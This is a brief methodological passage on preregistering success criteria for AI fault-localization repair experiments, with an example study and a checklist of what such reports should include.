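Before starting the reruns, the tester should write down the main comparison and the size of difference that would count as success. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* set a rule in advance that required a lead of at least five points over a random place, a better result than a fresh attempt, and confirmation in at least two model families. The method met none of these conditions. Without the rule, a reader might have taken its 3.2-point lead for a success.

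A report of a repair experiment should state:

- how the tester found the failures, and how many each exclusion removed
- the rule for choosing the capability and step
- what the tester restored, and how often a restored run matched the original
- which outputs the tester replaced, for how many steps, and in what form
- the number of reruns, and how many had to succeed
- the results of the placebo, wrong-step, wrong-capability and wrong-content controls, with intervals for the differences
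- the number of failures that no substitution repaired
- the effect of the same substitutions on successful runs
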